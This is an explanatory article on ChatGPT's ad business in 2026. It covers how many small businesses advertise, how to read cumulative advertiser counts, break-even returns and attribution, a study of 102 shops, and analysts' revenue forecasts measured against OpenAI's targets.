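OpenAI hasn't said how small a business must be to count as an SMB. The European Union's usual limit is 250 employees, while American government statistics often use 500. By either standard, a well-funded software start-up with 40 employees is an SMB. If it spends $30,000 a month on ChatGPT ads, OpenAI earns as much from it as from 40 shops that each spend $25 a day. So SMBs could provide a large share of ad revenue even if corner shops provide very little.

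The share of revenue from Ads Manager wouldn't settle the question either, because larger brands can use the tool too, as Digiday's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT ads business hits $1 billion run rate* (2026) points out. Some small firms also buy through an agency or a technology company instead.

A circulating claim that nearly 80% of the pilot's 600 advertisers were small or medium-sized is mistaken. It comes from the business website Don't Do It Yourself, which misreported OpenAI's March statement that nearly 80% of SMBs had signaled interest in ChatGPT ads. The claim would mean that about 480 such firms were advertising at a time when OpenAI was asking advertisers to commit $200,000.

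### How many businesses have advertised

The number of advertisers is better documented than their size. The table combines OpenAI's announcements with press reports. The May figure comes from PPC Land's *ChatGPT ads finally leave the US*, and the June figure from The Media Leader's *‘Impressive’ growth, but will it hit lofty targets?*. The 60,000 figure comes from MediaPost's *The AI Advertising Tipping Point*, a 12 October 2026 column discussing a report by Dan Salmon of New Street Research. MediaPost later dated the figure to 7 October.

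| Date in 2026 | Advertisers | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Over 600 | The American pilot |
| 5 May | Over 1,000 | Brands "running active campaigns" through Criteo alone |
| June | "Thousands" | All advertisers |
| 31 August | "Tens of thousands" | Advertisers that "now" use the platform |
| 7 October | Over 60,000 | Advertisers "now buying ads", in MediaPost's words |
| 21 October | Over 100,000 | Advertisers that "have run campaigns" since February |

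The Information and MediaPost both put the late-August number at about 20,000. If all these figures measure the same thing, OpenAI gained roughly 1,100 advertisers a day between 31 August and 7 October, and about 2,900 a day over the next two weeks.

Growth may have sped up somewhat, since in September OpenAI opened Ads Manager in seven Asian markets and connected it to Shopify, which made advertising easier for many small online shops. But the wording of the counts also changed. The August and early October figures describe businesses that were using or buying ads at the time, while the 21 October figure covers every business that had ever run a campaign.

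### Why 100,000 advertisers may not be 100,000 customers

A cumulative count never falls, even when advertisers stop buying ads. If Maria, the invented shoe seller from Ohio, had bought ads for one week in August and then stopped, she would still be among the 100,000. A count of active advertisers would no longer include her once she had been inactive for a set period, such as a month.

The number of businesses that have ever advertised can be much larger than the number advertising now. If 10,000 new businesses tried ChatGPT ads every month and each stopped after two months, 120,000 would have advertised after a year, but only 20,000 would be advertising at any one time. The cumulative total would grow by 10,000 a month, while the number of current advertisers would stay at 20,000 from the second month on.

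The dropout rate among advertisers isn't public. One would expect it to be fairly high, since a business can try the tool for a few days without a long commitment and may find that the ads lose money. OpenAI's $500 credit for new advertisers probably encouraged trials too.

The Information reported the October figure as more than 100,000 advertisers that "now use the platform", up from 20,000 in late August. This wording presents a cumulative count as a current one, which makes the fivefold growth look more certain than it is.

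The same problem affects MediaPost's headline *You're Not Hallucinating, ChatGPT Advertisers Jumped 67% In Just 14 Days* (2026). If the 60,000 advertisers on 7 October were all active, and another 25,000 businesses had already tried the ads and stopped, the cumulative total that day would have been 85,000. Only 15,000 businesses would then have joined in the next two weeks, or about 1,100 a day, so growth might not have sped up.

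MediaPost also projected that OpenAI would pass a million advertisers in less than a year. Ten days earlier, it had projected more than 500,000. Both projections fit a straight line through the latest two counts. That method is unreliable because one short interval can double the forecast. Even if the cumulative total reaches a million, the number of active advertisers could be much lower.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI counts each company, brand or account as one advertiser. A business that opened a second account because it had chosen the wrong currency in the first could be counted more than once, as could a group that advertises several brands.

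### What the counts reveal about money

Suppose all 20,000 advertisers in late August had been small firms spending $25 a day, the American minimum budget, every day of the year. They would have paid:

20,000 × $25 × 365 = $182.5 million

That is about 18% of $1 billion, so the other 82% had to come from advertisers spending more than the minimum.

Dividing the $1 billion annual run rate by 20,000 advertisers gives an average of $50,000 a year each, or $137 a day. In March, the average was about $167,000 a year. Since then, revenue has grown tenfold and the number of advertisers about 33-fold, as one would expect if many smaller buyers joined.

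Not all of the newcomers were tiny. If the original 600 advertisers had kept spending at their March rate of $100 million a year, the other 19,400 would have had to spend $900 million a year, or about $46,000 each ($127 a day). Some of the original advertisers have probably raised their budgets, which would lower this figure, but shops on the minimum budget can't have produced most of the growth.

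An average still doesn't show how spending divides between small and large firms. The next table assumes an invented split of 19,000 small advertisers and 1,000 large ones, which together spend $1 billion a year. The rows differ only in how much the small firms spend.

| Yearly spending per small firm | Small firms' share of revenue | Yearly spending per large firm |
|---|---|---|
| $3,000 | 6% | $943,000 |
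| $9,125 ($25 a day) | 17% | $827,000 |
| $25,000 | 48% | $525,000 |

All three rows have the same number of advertisers and the same average, and OpenAI could fairly call the small firms' share "material" in each. The first two may be closer to reality if a few accounts dominate revenue. SE Ranking found that 13.6% of the ads it saw came from one company, BestMoney, which is some evidence that they do, although a share of ads on test prompts isn't a share of revenue.

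EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports later figures from OpenAI's chief financial officer, who said in early December that the ad business had been running at $2 billion a year before the holiday period and at $3 billion after Cyber Monday, on 30 November. If all 100,000 businesses in the October count spent $25 every day, they would pay $912.5 million a year, or 46% of $2 billion. If each bought only one week of ads for $175, they would pay a total of $17.5 million, or less than 1% of $2 billion.

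The holiday jump also shows how quickly small firms' share of revenue can change. Small firms that together spend $500 million a year would provide 25% of revenue at a $2 billion run rate. If large retailers then raised their budgets for Cyber Monday and the run rate reached $3 billion, the same firms would provide about 17% without having cut their spending. If small online shops were behind the jump, their share would have risen instead. A percentage from OpenAI would therefore need a date and a period to be useful.

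### Car washes and dry cleaners

OpenAI has been trying to attract very small businesses as well as start-ups. In July, The Information reported that OpenAI executives had told some advertising-technology firms that small local businesses, "such as car washes or dry cleaners", were a priority. The report relied on one unnamed person who had spoken with the executives, so it is better evidence of OpenAI's plans than of who was buying ads. An agency executive also told The Information that OpenAI was adding ads meant to prompt a purchase, a booking or an inquiry, which suit small firms better than ads meant to build brand awareness.

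The article described this as direct competition with Meta. Many local businesses already advertise on Facebook and Instagram, so OpenAI has to persuade them to spend more on advertising or to move part of a small budget to ChatGPT.

Whether ChatGPT ads are profitable for such a business depends heavily on repeat customers. Suppose a dry cleaner makes $10 on an order, pays $3 a click and gains one new customer from every ten clicks. Each new customer costs $30, so the dry cleaner breaks even only on that customer's third order. A car wash could recover the cost similarly by selling monthly memberships. A roofer who makes $1,000 on a job can afford far more clicks per new customer, even if none of them return.

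Few people will drive across a city to wash a car, so the car wash also has to reach people nearby who are asking ChatGPT something relevant. In a small town, there may be too few of them to use up $25 a day. In that case, the owner pays nothing for the unused budget but gains little from the time spent setting up the campaign.

### Companies that buy ads for local businesses

It makes sense for OpenAI to approach small-business owners through other companies. A car wash owner may never open Ads Manager, but may already pay a marketing firm to manage the business's website and Google ads. One such firm is Scorpion, an American company that serves local businesses. EMARKETER's *Openai Trends & Statistics* lists a 23 July article about Scorpion bringing ChatGPT ads to its clients. According to the summary, a weak reputation "can still sink conversions". For example, a plumber with poor reviews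 may pay for a click and then lose the customer, who reads the reviews before calling.

Buying ads through a marketing firm saves the owner work but usually adds a fee. If a business pays a firm $1,000 a month and the firm keeps $300, only $700 is left for ads. At $3.50 a click, that buys 200 clicks instead of about 285. The fee is worth paying if the firm's experience makes up for the loss of about 85 clicks, for example by keeping ads out of conversations that bring in people who won't buy.

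Criteo does something similar for online retailers. The 1,000 brands with active campaigns through Criteo in May equaled about 6% of its roughly 17,000 clients. Many of those brands are probably medium-sized, because Criteo still had a $50,000 minimum at the time. They could count as SMBs under a broad definition, but they have little in common with very small businesses such as dry cleaners.

These intermediaries make the advertiser counts harder to interpret. If a marketing firm runs ads for 500 plumbers, OpenAI might count 500 advertisers or one, depending on how the firm sets up its accounts. A plumber could also advertise on ChatGPT without ever using the self-serve tool.

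### Few names and no budgets

Small firms have had little reason to let competitors know what they spend on ChatGPT ads or which ads work, so it is hard to find a named small business that has given both its budget and its reasons for advertising. The pilot's large advertisers, such as Target and Adobe, were easier to identify.

OpenAI's own announcements don't provide the missing information about small-business advertisers. On 31 August, OpenAI cited an online retailer as evidence that the ads were working, but didn't give the retailer's name, size or budget. The retailer may be a one-person shop or a company with hundreds of employees, so a small business owner can't learn much from its example about whether $25 a day is enough.

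## Results that advertisers have reported

In the most detailed independent study so far, 82% of the online shops that advertised in ChatGPT recorded no purchases from their ads. Some advertisers have reported good returns, but most seem to be larger than a typical small shop, and OpenAI picked several of the examples.

### What a click has to earn

An ad pays for itself if the extra gross profit it brings in covers its cost. Gross profit is what remains of a sale after the cost of the goods and of handling the order. Maria, the invented shoe seller from Ohio, makes $40 on a $120 pair. At $4 a click, ten clicks cost her $40, so at least one visitor in ten has to buy:

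$4 per click ÷ $40 per order = 10%

A furniture shop that makes $400 on a sofa needs only one buyer in a hundred.

Many advertisers instead look at return on ad spend (ROAS), which is sales divided by the cost of the ads. ROAS is easy to misread because sales aren't profit. A shop with a 30% gross margin that gets $3 in sales for each dollar of ads makes 90 cents in gross profit, so it loses 10 cents per ad dollar. It breaks even at a ROAS of 1 ÷ 0.30, or about 3.33x.

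| Gross margin | Break-even return | Result per $1 of ads at a 3x return |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5x | Loses 40 cents |
| 30% | 3.33x | Loses 10 cents |
| 40% | 2.5x | Makes 20 cents |
| 60% | 1.67x | Makes 80 cents |

Repeat orders, as in the dry cleaner's case, lower the return a business needs on the first one.

### The cases OpenAI chose

OpenAI wrote in its 31 August post that one online retailer had achieved a 3x return over 28 days. Maria keeps a third of each sale before ad costs, so she would only break even with the same return. OpenAI didn't give the retailer's margin, so outsiders can't tell whether it made money.

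A single case chosen by OpenAI also can't show what results advertisers usually get. OpenAI had about 20,000 advertisers at the time, so even if only one in a hundred had reached 3x, it would have had 200 success stories to choose from.

OpenAI's other example was a technology partner that reported that more than 80% of its "ad-driven ChatGPT traffic" came from new customers. That would be useful to a shop, since new customers are less likely to have bought without the ad. But traffic means visits, and many visitors buy nothing. Websites also often use cookies to recognize returning visitors, so an existing customer with a new phone can be counted as new. OpenAI didn't explain how the partner identified new customers.

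OpenAI has also published success stories that name the advertiser. Stream, which sells chat and video software to developers, reported a return of about 2x between 5 June and 5 August, according to OpenAI's *Stream turns developer questions into qualified pipeline*. With that return, a shop with a 30% margin would lose 40 cents on each dollar it spent on ads, while a software company with an 80% margin would make 60 cents. The "pipeline" in the title usually means possible deals, so the actual return may be lower if Stream counted deals it hadn't closed. Stream spent about $10,000 on each of its test groups, which would take an advertiser spending $25 a day 400 days.

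Jotform, whose online form builder has more than 40 million users, reported that over 10% of its ad clicks in July led to sign-ups. Each sign-up cost about 30% less than one from paid search, according to OpenAI's *Jotform builds a new discovery and acquisition playbook*. This is better evidence than Stream's result, because Jotform compared ChatGPT with its own advertising elsewhere. But people can sign up for Jotform without paying, so its sign-up rate is a poor guide to how many visitors would buy a product such as shoes. Jotform also ran campaigns around its own brand, which may have reached people who already planned to use it.

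A small firm would find it hard to copy the work behind Jotform's figures. Since April, its marketing team had made more than 100 changes to its campaigns, ads and landing pages. Better landing pages alone raised the sign-up rate 2.5 times in some campaigns, so a business with a poor website may do much worse with the same ads.

### What agencies said in August

Days before OpenAI announced its $1 billion run rate, agencies were complaining on LinkedIn that the ads weren't working (MediaPost, *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B*, 2026). Similar complaints went back to the pilot. Mindgruve (2026), an agency that took part, wrote that its results "lagged the hype".

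Peter Jaffray, who runs the Canadian agency Choice OMG, spent $415 on three ChatGPT ad campaigns over two weeks in June, according to MediaPost's *Data Reveals ChatGPT Ads Not Performing*. The campaigns brought nearly 9,000 views and 60 clicks at about $7 each, but no buyers. Jaffray thought the clicks came from real people who weren't interested.

Sixty clicks are too few for most online shops to measure how often visitors buy. If 1.17% of visitors buy, which is the average for Google search ads in the study described below, there is about a 49% chance that 60 visitors buy nothing. Maria could learn more from a test of this size because, at $4 a click, she needs one visitor in ten to buy. If her ads were doing that well, the chance of no sales from 60 clicks would be only about 0.2%. A shop with low-priced goods can therefore learn from a small test that it should stop, while a sofa seller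 would learn very little.

OpenAI reported 57 clicks on a campaign by Nicholas Verity, head of the sales-lead agency Cleverly, but Google Analytics recorded fewer than 20 visits. He got no conversions, and he paused the campaign because he couldn't justify spending more when the figures didn't match. Daniel Johnson of We Scale Startups had also seen mismatches, "not always in the same direction".

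A mismatch doesn't prove that OpenAI charged for false clicks. Google Analytics can miss people who block tracking or leave before the page loads, and it may count several clicks by one person as a single visit. But OpenAI's review crawlers can also add visits that nobody paid for. A gap as large as Verity's still matters to a small buyer, because if each of the 57 clicks had cost $4, each recorded visit would have cost more than $11.

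These accounts are no more representative than OpenAI's. Most came from one LinkedIn discussion, which people with good results had less reason to join, and one commenter was repeating what he had heard about someone else's $1,000 test. Jaffray's campaign ran in June, two months before OpenAI made automated bidding the default, so it may be a poor guide to how the ads perform now.

### Larger tests

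In September, Search Engine Journal's *6 Months Into ChatGPT Ads* collected results from advertisers that had spent more.

| Advertiser | Spending | Average cost per click | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostinger, a web-hosting company | Nearly $70,000 | At first, no higher than on Google search | Some purchases, but uneven traffic quality |
| An online retailer working with the agency Common Thread Collective | $9,620 | $4.41 | $19,000 to $38,000 in sales credited to the ads |
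| A business-to-business campaign run by Floyd Blaikie's team | About 7,000 Canadian dollars | $9.29 | 5 of 146 identified organizations were suitable customers |
| Synter | $4,429 | $9.89 | Clicks cost $5.10 in Britain, $10.62 in the US and $22.89 in New Zealand |

Common Thread Collective's case looks the most encouraging, but its published figures don't agree. The agency estimated a return of 3.3x to 6.8x, while dividing the stated sales by the stated spending gives about 2x to 4x, possibly because the estimates cover a different period. The range matters more than this mismatch, because the return depends on which rule the agency used to credit sales to the ads. With a 30% margin, the retailer would have lost about $3,900 under the strictest rule and made about $1,800 under the most generous one.

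Blaikie's team found its problem only because it used a separate tool to identify the organizations behind 336 clicks. Those clicks cost $9.29 each, or about $3,100 in total, which is more than $600 for each of the five suitable organizations. Osmundson (2026) recommends in *ChatGPT Ads Are Growing Fast* that firms that sell through inquiries judge the ads by sales and suitable leads, because cheap clicks can mislead.

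The click rate on ChatGPT ads is low and has changed little since the pilot. The Keyword reported that Adthena measured it at 0.91% during the pilot, compared with 6.4% for Google search ads. Jaffray later got about 0.6%, Blaikie 0.7% and Common Thread Collective 0.94%. Advertisers who pay per click aren't charged when people ignore their ads, but they may struggle to get enough visitors. Hostinger found that ads about a specific use did better than broad ones, which may help small specialists slightly.

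OpenAI still has no performance benchmarks, so a newcomer has little to compare these results with. Blaikie and Synter both paid well above the suggested starting bid of $3 to $5, which is easy to mistake for a benchmark. At the $10.62 that Synter paid in the United States, more than one in four of Maria's visitors would have to buy.

### Sales data from 102 shops

Maximilian Kaiser of the Vienna University of Economics and Business and Christian Schulze of the Frankfurt School of Finance & Management used shops' own sales records, rather than success stories, to compare visits from ChatGPT ads with visits from Google search ads. The table shows their main results, from the Frankfurt School's *ChatGPT advertising delivers more than six times less value for money* (2026).

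| | ChatGPT ads | Google search ads |
|---|---|---|
| Visits that led to a purchase | 0.37% | 1.17% |
| Sales per visit | $0.89 | $2.45 |
| Sales per dollar of advertising | $0.52 | $3.40 |

A shop that made 52 cents in sales per dollar of advertising would lose money even if its goods cost it nothing. If 0.37% of Maria's visitors bought, she would need about 270 clicks for one sale. Those clicks would cost her about $1,080 at $4 each, and she would make $40 on the sale. She could pay only about 15 cents a click to break even.

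The last row of the table is less certain than the other two because the comparison per dollar is an estimate, as Southern (2026) points out in *ChatGPT Ads Vs. Google Search Ads*. The researchers relied on publicly reported prices for ChatGPT clicks. The largest known account paid $1.72 per click, according to Rijo (2026) in *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads*. Dividing the $0.89 earned per visit by $1.72 gives the 52 cents in the table. At $4 a click, the return would be 22 cents. To match Google's return, a ChatGPT click would have to cost about 26 cents.

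Of the 102 advertisers with complete revenue data, 82% recorded no purchases, but some of them may have bought very few clicks. A shop with 60 clicks and a purchase rate of 0.37% has about an 80% chance of recording no sale. All the recorded purchases came from about 18 shops, so a few unusual ones could have moved the averages considerably. Even so, the averages would have to be wrong by a very large factor for the ads to earn back their cost at a shop like Maria's.

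The data on paid visits come from the United States and end on 22 August, before OpenAI made several improvements. They also don't represent the smallest sellers well, because the wider group of 1,898 shops in the study had combined sales of about $16 billion a year, or more than $8 million each on average. A small shop could do better if it sells something unusual that ChatGPT users are asking about, or worse if its website is hard to use.

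Unpaid visits from ChatGPT were much more valuable than ad clicks. *ChatGPT's paid traffic is worth far less than Google's* (von Hoffman, 2026) reported that before the ads arrived, 2.21% of people who followed an ordinary link from ChatGPT to a shop bought something, about six times the rate for the ads. The difference is plausible because ChatGPT may have recommended the shop in its answer, while an ad appears below the answer. A small business that hears a sales pitch about eager ChatGPT shoppers may therefore want to ask whether those shoppers clicked ads. For example, Adobe found that visitors from AI services brought American retailers 83% more revenue per visit in September, but that figure covers AI referrals broadly.

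Kaiser and Schulze did use a control group, but they measured how ads affected unpaid visits from ChatGPT to shops, not how many sales the ads caused. They compared the European Union, where ads hadn't started, with countries where they had, and estimated that these visits fell by 6% to 8% after ads arrived. A shop that used to get 1,000 such visits would lose 60 to 80 of them, and perhaps one or two sales, whether or not it advertises.

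### Sales that would have happened anyway

Crediting a sale to an ad is called attribution. OpenAI's reports can credit an ad with a sale to someone who had already decided to buy.

Google's figures have the same weakness. Someone who types a shop's name into Google and clicks its ad was probably going there already. Google's advantage in sales caused by ads could therefore be smaller than its advantage in recorded sales.

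Counting sales after views alone adds to the problem, because an ad seen by more people will also reach more who were about to buy anyway. OpenAI argues that people may see an ad and buy later without clicking it, which is possible.

A test with a control group can separate the two. Think with Google, Google's marketing site, calls this incrementality testing. The advertiser randomly divides people into two groups, shows ads to only one, and compares their purchases. Suppose Maria could spend $400 to show her ad to 10,000 people and withhold it from another 10,000. In the first group, 20 people buy shoes, six of them after clicking the ad. In the second group, 15 people buy shoes.

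| How Maria counts | Sales credited to the ad | Return on $400 | Gross profit after ad costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales after a click | 6 | 1.8x | –$160 |
| Sales after a click or a view | 20 | 6x | $400 |
| Extra sales compared with the control group | 5 | 1.5x | –$200 |

Maria would believe she had made $400 when she had lost $200. Even this test is too small to trust, because a difference of five sales between groups of this size could easily be due to chance.

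No advertiser appears to have published a randomized test showing how many extra sales ChatGPT ads cause. INCRMNTAL has announced what it calls the first proof that the ads work. The company sells software for estimating the sales that ads cause, so it has an interest in persuading advertisers that they can measure this, although it also expected the measurement problem to be "worse than anything we've seen in mobile".

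A shop can run its own rough version by advertising in some ZIP codes and not in others, then comparing all its orders from each, including those that Ads Manager doesn't credit to the ads. This works better for a plumber who gets many calls from each part of a city than for Maria. At $4 a click, her weekly budget buys about 44 visits. Even if one visitor in ten bought something, she would have to detect four extra orders a week amid the normal variation in her sales.

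## Analysts' reactions to the $1 billion figure

In 2026, OpenAI will probably earn about a third of the $2.5 billion in ad revenue it told investors to expect. Analysts disagree far more about 2030. Their forecasts run from about $5 billion for all chatbots in the United States to $102 billion for ChatGPT alone.

### The targets

In April, Axios reported that OpenAI expected ad revenue of $2.5 billion in 2026, $11 billion in 2027, $25 billion in 2028, $53 billion in 2029 and $100 billion in 2030. David Dugan, who leads OpenAI's Ads Solutions team, repeated the 2030 goal at the Cannes Lions advertising festival in June, according to investingLive (2026), which estimated that the goal was roughly half of Meta's current ad income.

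The targets assume that OpenAI's products will have 2.75 billion weekly users by 2030, so each user would have to bring in about $36 a year. In August, with a $1 billion run rate and a billion weekly users, the figure was about $1. User growth would therefore increase revenue less than threefold, and the rest would have to come from more ads or higher prices. Meta, with about 3.5 billion daily users, already earns more than $36 a year from each, so the figure isn't absurd. But Meta can put an ad after every few posts in a feed, while ChatGPT has one place for ads, below an answer.

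### What the $1 billion was worth

OpenAI didn't say which period it annualized to get $1 billion. Digiday used a monthly figure of about $83 million, but Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI's David Dugan says ChatGPT ads passed a $1bn run rate* that neither OpenAI nor Dugan appears to have published one. A week of $19 million or a day of $2.7 million would give the same run rate. Because the business is growing so fast, annualizing a shorter, more recent period gives a higher number.

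OpenAI also had a reason to publicize the milestone. It was preparing to sell shares to the public and was under pressure to justify a valuation of $852 billion, according to CNBC's report, which Rijo cites.

Nate Elliott, the principal analyst for AI in marketing at the research firm EMARKETER, said OpenAI had built its ad business "with amazing speed" but was on course to miss its own goals "by a country mile", according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s $1 billion ad run rate* (2026). He argued that OpenAI's target for 2026 is money earned during the year, and eight months had passed before the business reached a $1 billion run rate.

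A rough calculation supports him. It is only an illustration, because OpenAI has published just a few points along the way. Suppose the run rate grew by the same percentage every day, from the $100 million of 26 March to $1 billion on 31 August, 158 days later. The average run rate over that time is the increase divided by the natural logarithm of the tenfold rise:

($1,000 million – $100 million) ÷ ln(10) = $391 million a year

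That comes to about $169 million over 158 days. With a few million more from the first weeks of the pilot, OpenAI had earned roughly $175 million from ads since February.

On this path, the run rate doubled about every seven weeks. If that pace had continued through December 31, the run rate would have reached $5.9 billion, and OpenAI would have earned about $1.1 billion in 2026, or 44% of the target.

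The result doesn't depend much on the shape of the curve. If the run rate had instead risen by the same dollar amount every day, OpenAI would have earned more by August (about $250 million) but only about $700 million for the whole year.

To reach $2.5 billion, OpenAI had to earn about $2.3 billion in the last four months. That would have required an average run rate of about $7 billion, seven times the one it had just announced. EMARKETER's article was slightly more optimistic than its analyst and suggested that rapid growth and holiday spending could bring the target closer. Both could help, but not enough for OpenAI to reach the target.

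### Ad revenue since August

The latest figures are the run rates that Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, gave in early December. The higher one, $3 billion, is based on one day's sales, on Cyber Monday, according to iProUP's *OpenAI gana millones con la publicidad de ChatGPT* (2026). Friar warned that Cyber Monday is exceptional for retailers and that it was too early to know whether the pace would last.

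A run rate of $3 billion equals $8.2 million in sales a day, and a run rate of $2 billion equals $5.5 million. If sales fell back after one day at the higher rate, the extra $1 billion in run rate represented less than $3 million in actual revenue.

The table extends the illustration to the end of the year. The middle rows assume that Friar's $2 billion figure applies to 26 November, the start of the Thanksgiving shopping weekend, and that the run rate rose smoothly until then.

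| Run rate after 31 August | Ad revenue in 2026 | Share of the $2.5 billion target |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at $1 billion | $510 million | 20% |
| Reaches $2 billion by 26 November and stays there | $710 million | 28% |
| Reaches $2 billion by 26 November, then averages $3 billion | $810 million | 32% |
| Keeps doubling every seven weeks | $1.1 billion | 44% |

The actual result is probably close to the two middle rows. The dates could be off by a few weeks, but no plausible adjustment brings OpenAI near $2.5 billion. Elliott has been right about 2026 so far.

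Growth also seems to have slowed. The run rate doubled about every seven weeks in the spring and summer but took about 12 weeks to double in the autumn, even though OpenAI added 37 countries and the Shopify connection in that time. Percentage growth normally slows as a business gets bigger, and doubling in 12 weeks is still very fast.

AdClarity, which tracks online advertising, estimated that advertisers spent $70.7 million on ChatGPT ads in October, less than the roughly $120 million OpenAI would have earned that month on the smooth path. iProUP cautions that AdClarity's number doesn't represent OpenAI's worldwide revenue, so it may leave out some countries or ads. The estimate is still another reason not to assume that OpenAI earned much more than the table suggests.

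OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a revised target for 2026 or any later year.

### Why Elliott expects a small market

Elliott had doubted the targets long before August. On 1 May, in EMARKETER's podcast episode *AI Assistants That Sell You Things On The Side*, he called the $100 billion goal "banana pants crazy" and noted that Google had needed two decades to earn that much from ads. To reach it, he said, more people would have to use chatbots, choose ChatGPT over its rivals, and stay on the plans with ads. Their conversations would also have to suit advertising, the ads would have to work extremely well, and OpenAI would have to build the technology and expand from one country to some 200.

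OpenAI has since made progress on the last two points, with the tools in Ads Manager and launches in 89 countries. It has also begun to test new formats, which Elliott complained in May it wasn't doing. The evidence on how well the ads work is much weaker, as the study of 102 online shops found.

In his own forecast, which appeared on 4 June, he expects American spending on ads in or next to AI content to rise from $32 billion in 2026 to $68 billion in 2030. PPC Land (2026) gives the totals, and EMARKETER's *The AI advertising race isn't playing out as expected for marketers* gives most of the shares behind this table.

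| Where the ad appears | 2026 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| In ordinary search results, next to an AI summary | $26.4 billion | $39.6 billion |
| In a search engine's chat mode, such as Google's AI Mode | About $5 billion | About $23 billion |
| In a chatbot such as ChatGPT | Under $1 billion | $5.4 billion |

Chatbots would thus get about 8% of the money in 2030, and Google would get much of the rest. Elliott has three main reasons.

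Chatbots have few places for ads, and according to PPC Land, Elliott thinks they would have to put ads in nearly every commercial answer just to reach his modest forecast. SE Ranking found ads on about 26% of its commercial prompts, so ChatGPT could show roughly four times as many ads before every commercial answer had one. At the same prices and level of use, that would raise the $2 billion run rate to about $8 billion, though this is a crude estimate.

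Elliott also expects prices to fall, from the pilot's $60 per thousand views to about $15 by 2030. By his account, OpenAI expects about half of its $100 billion to come from the United States. At $15, earning $50 billion there would take 3.3 trillion ad views a year, or about 27 a day for every person in the country. Even at $60, it would take almost seven a day. Elliott's forecast would require about three a day at $15.

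His remaining reason is Google's position. He says people search on Google more than they did before chatbots became popular, and that regular AI users are more likely than average to search several times a day. If chatbots add to search instead of replacing it, advertisers don't need to move their search budgets. People searching on Google are also often looking for something to buy, while many ChatGPT users want help with an email or code.

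### An American forecast and a global target

Headlines that compare $5.4 billion with $100 billion exaggerate the gap, because the first figure covers only the United States and the second covers the world. Elliott himself made the fairer comparison on LinkedIn, writing that the whole American market would be a tenth of the $50 billion OpenAI expects there. If the rest of the world spent as much as the United States, the global chatbot market would be about $11 billion, or a ninth of OpenAI's goal. Goodwin, in *OpenAI’s ChatGPT ads could miss $100 billion revenue target*, likewise puts the likely shortfall at 90%.

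The sources disagree on whether the $5.4 billion includes Google's AI Mode. Goodwin lists it among the chatbots, but PPC Land and EMARKETER's own article put it in the separate category for search engines, which is probably correct. If Goodwin were right, even less of the money would be left for ChatGPT.

EMARKETER has also changed its forecast. On the May podcast, the host quoted its existing forecast for American "AI search" ads as $2 billion in 2026 and $25 billion in 2029, and Elliott said he was working on an update. The June version uses different categories, so it's hard to tell how much of the change reflects a new opinion about chatbots. Its projections for 2030 can't be very certain, since the forecast had to be rebuilt after a few months.

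The forecast for 2026 looks sound. If ChatGPT ads earn $700 million to $800 million worldwide this year, the US portion is smaller, and other chatbots would have to sell a lot of ads to push the US total above $1 billion.

The forecast for 2030 looks less reliable. If 60% of the $2 billion run rate in November came from the United States (OpenAI hasn't published the share), American advertisers would already be spending at an annual rate of $1.2 billion on ChatGPT alone. That spending would have to grow by only about 46% a year to reach $5.4 billion in 2030, which is slow compared with any growth OpenAI has reported so far. Elliott could therefore be too pessimistic about chatbots and still be right that OpenAI will miss $100 billion.

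### The case for much more

On 14 April, the bank Barclays forecast that ChatGPT ads would bring in $2.4 billion in 2026 and $102 billion in 2030. Both numbers are very close to OpenAI's own forecasts. According to PPC Land, Barclays assumed that ad prices would recover quickly and that people would ask ChatGPT many more questions.

The assumption about prices has failed so far. In October, The Information's *OpenAI Accelerates Ad Sprint With Meta Hires, Slashed Prices* reported that OpenAI had cut its ad prices. Revenue can still rise if OpenAI sells enough extra ads. Barclays' forecast for 2026 is also going to be wrong by about as much as OpenAI's target. On LinkedIn, Elliott attributed the high forecasts for chatbots to "lazy forecasting, and obvious ulterior motives", but called this a guess.

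The optimists' best argument is speed. OpenAI reached a $1 billion pace in less than 200 days, while Google took roughly four years, according to *ChatGPT Ads Hit $1 Billion Faster Than Google Ever Did* by PYMNTS, a news and research company that covers payments. PYMNTS also found that ChatGPT's share of consumer product research had risen from 2% to 30% in two years. If that continues, far more conversations will suit ads.

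The comparison with Google favors OpenAI, though, because Google began selling search ads in 2000, when far fewer people and businesses were online. OpenAI started with hundreds of millions of users, and its advertisers had long experience of buying clicks. Its early growth is therefore better evidence of the size of ChatGPT's audience than of the quality of the ads. John Battelle, who wrote a history of Google called *The Search*, was also wary of the comparison. In *Comparing OpenAI’s Ad Platform to Early Google and Facebook Growth*, Battelle (2026) called OpenAI's announcement "thirsty" and concluded that its situation was different, though the company clearly hoped to repeat the earlier success.

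New countries also help growth. OpenAI opened in 26 of them as late as 21 October, so their advertisers contributed little to the 2026 figures and will count for a full year in 2027. But most of the large, rich markets were already open by the end of August, and each country can provide this boost only once.

Even so, the $11 billion target for 2027 is less far-fetched than it looks after the miss in 2026. If the holiday peak fades, leaving the run rate at $2 billion at the start of January, and the run rate then doubles about every 12 weeks, as it seems to have done in the autumn, OpenAI would earn about $12 billion in 2027. That would require sustaining the autumn's growth for a whole year and finishing with a run rate above $35 billion, which seems unlikely. If the run rate doubled every six months instead, OpenAI would earn about $4 billion.

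Some forecasts fall between the extremes. Before ChatGPT had shown any ads, Mark Mahaney of the investment bank Evercore ISI estimated that they could bring in $25 billion a year by 2030, according to *OpenAI could generate $25 billion in annual ad revenue by 2030*. He noted that Google's search and YouTube businesses had probably earned close to $300 billion from ads in 2025, so OpenAI could meet his forecast and become a serious competitor without overtaking anyone.

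| Forecast | 2026 | 2030 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's target | $2.5 billion | $100 billion | OpenAI's ads worldwide |
| Barclays | $2.4 billion | $102 billion | ChatGPT ads |
| Mahaney | – | $25 billion | OpenAI's ads |
| Elliott | Under $1 billion | $5.4 billion | All chatbots, United States only |

The figures to December support Elliott on 2026 but don't yet settle 2030. OpenAI's revenue is about $750 million this year, and it would have to grow 3.4-fold every year for four years to reach $100 billion, or 2.4-fold to reach Mahaney's $25 billion. Mahaney's number looks much easier to believe, although that growth would still be remarkable.

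### What the forecasts mean for small firms

To explain why prices would fall, Elliott compared the pilot's $60 price to that of a Super Bowl ad and said the corner deli wouldn't pay either. Ads Manager has since removed price as an obstacle for small businesses.

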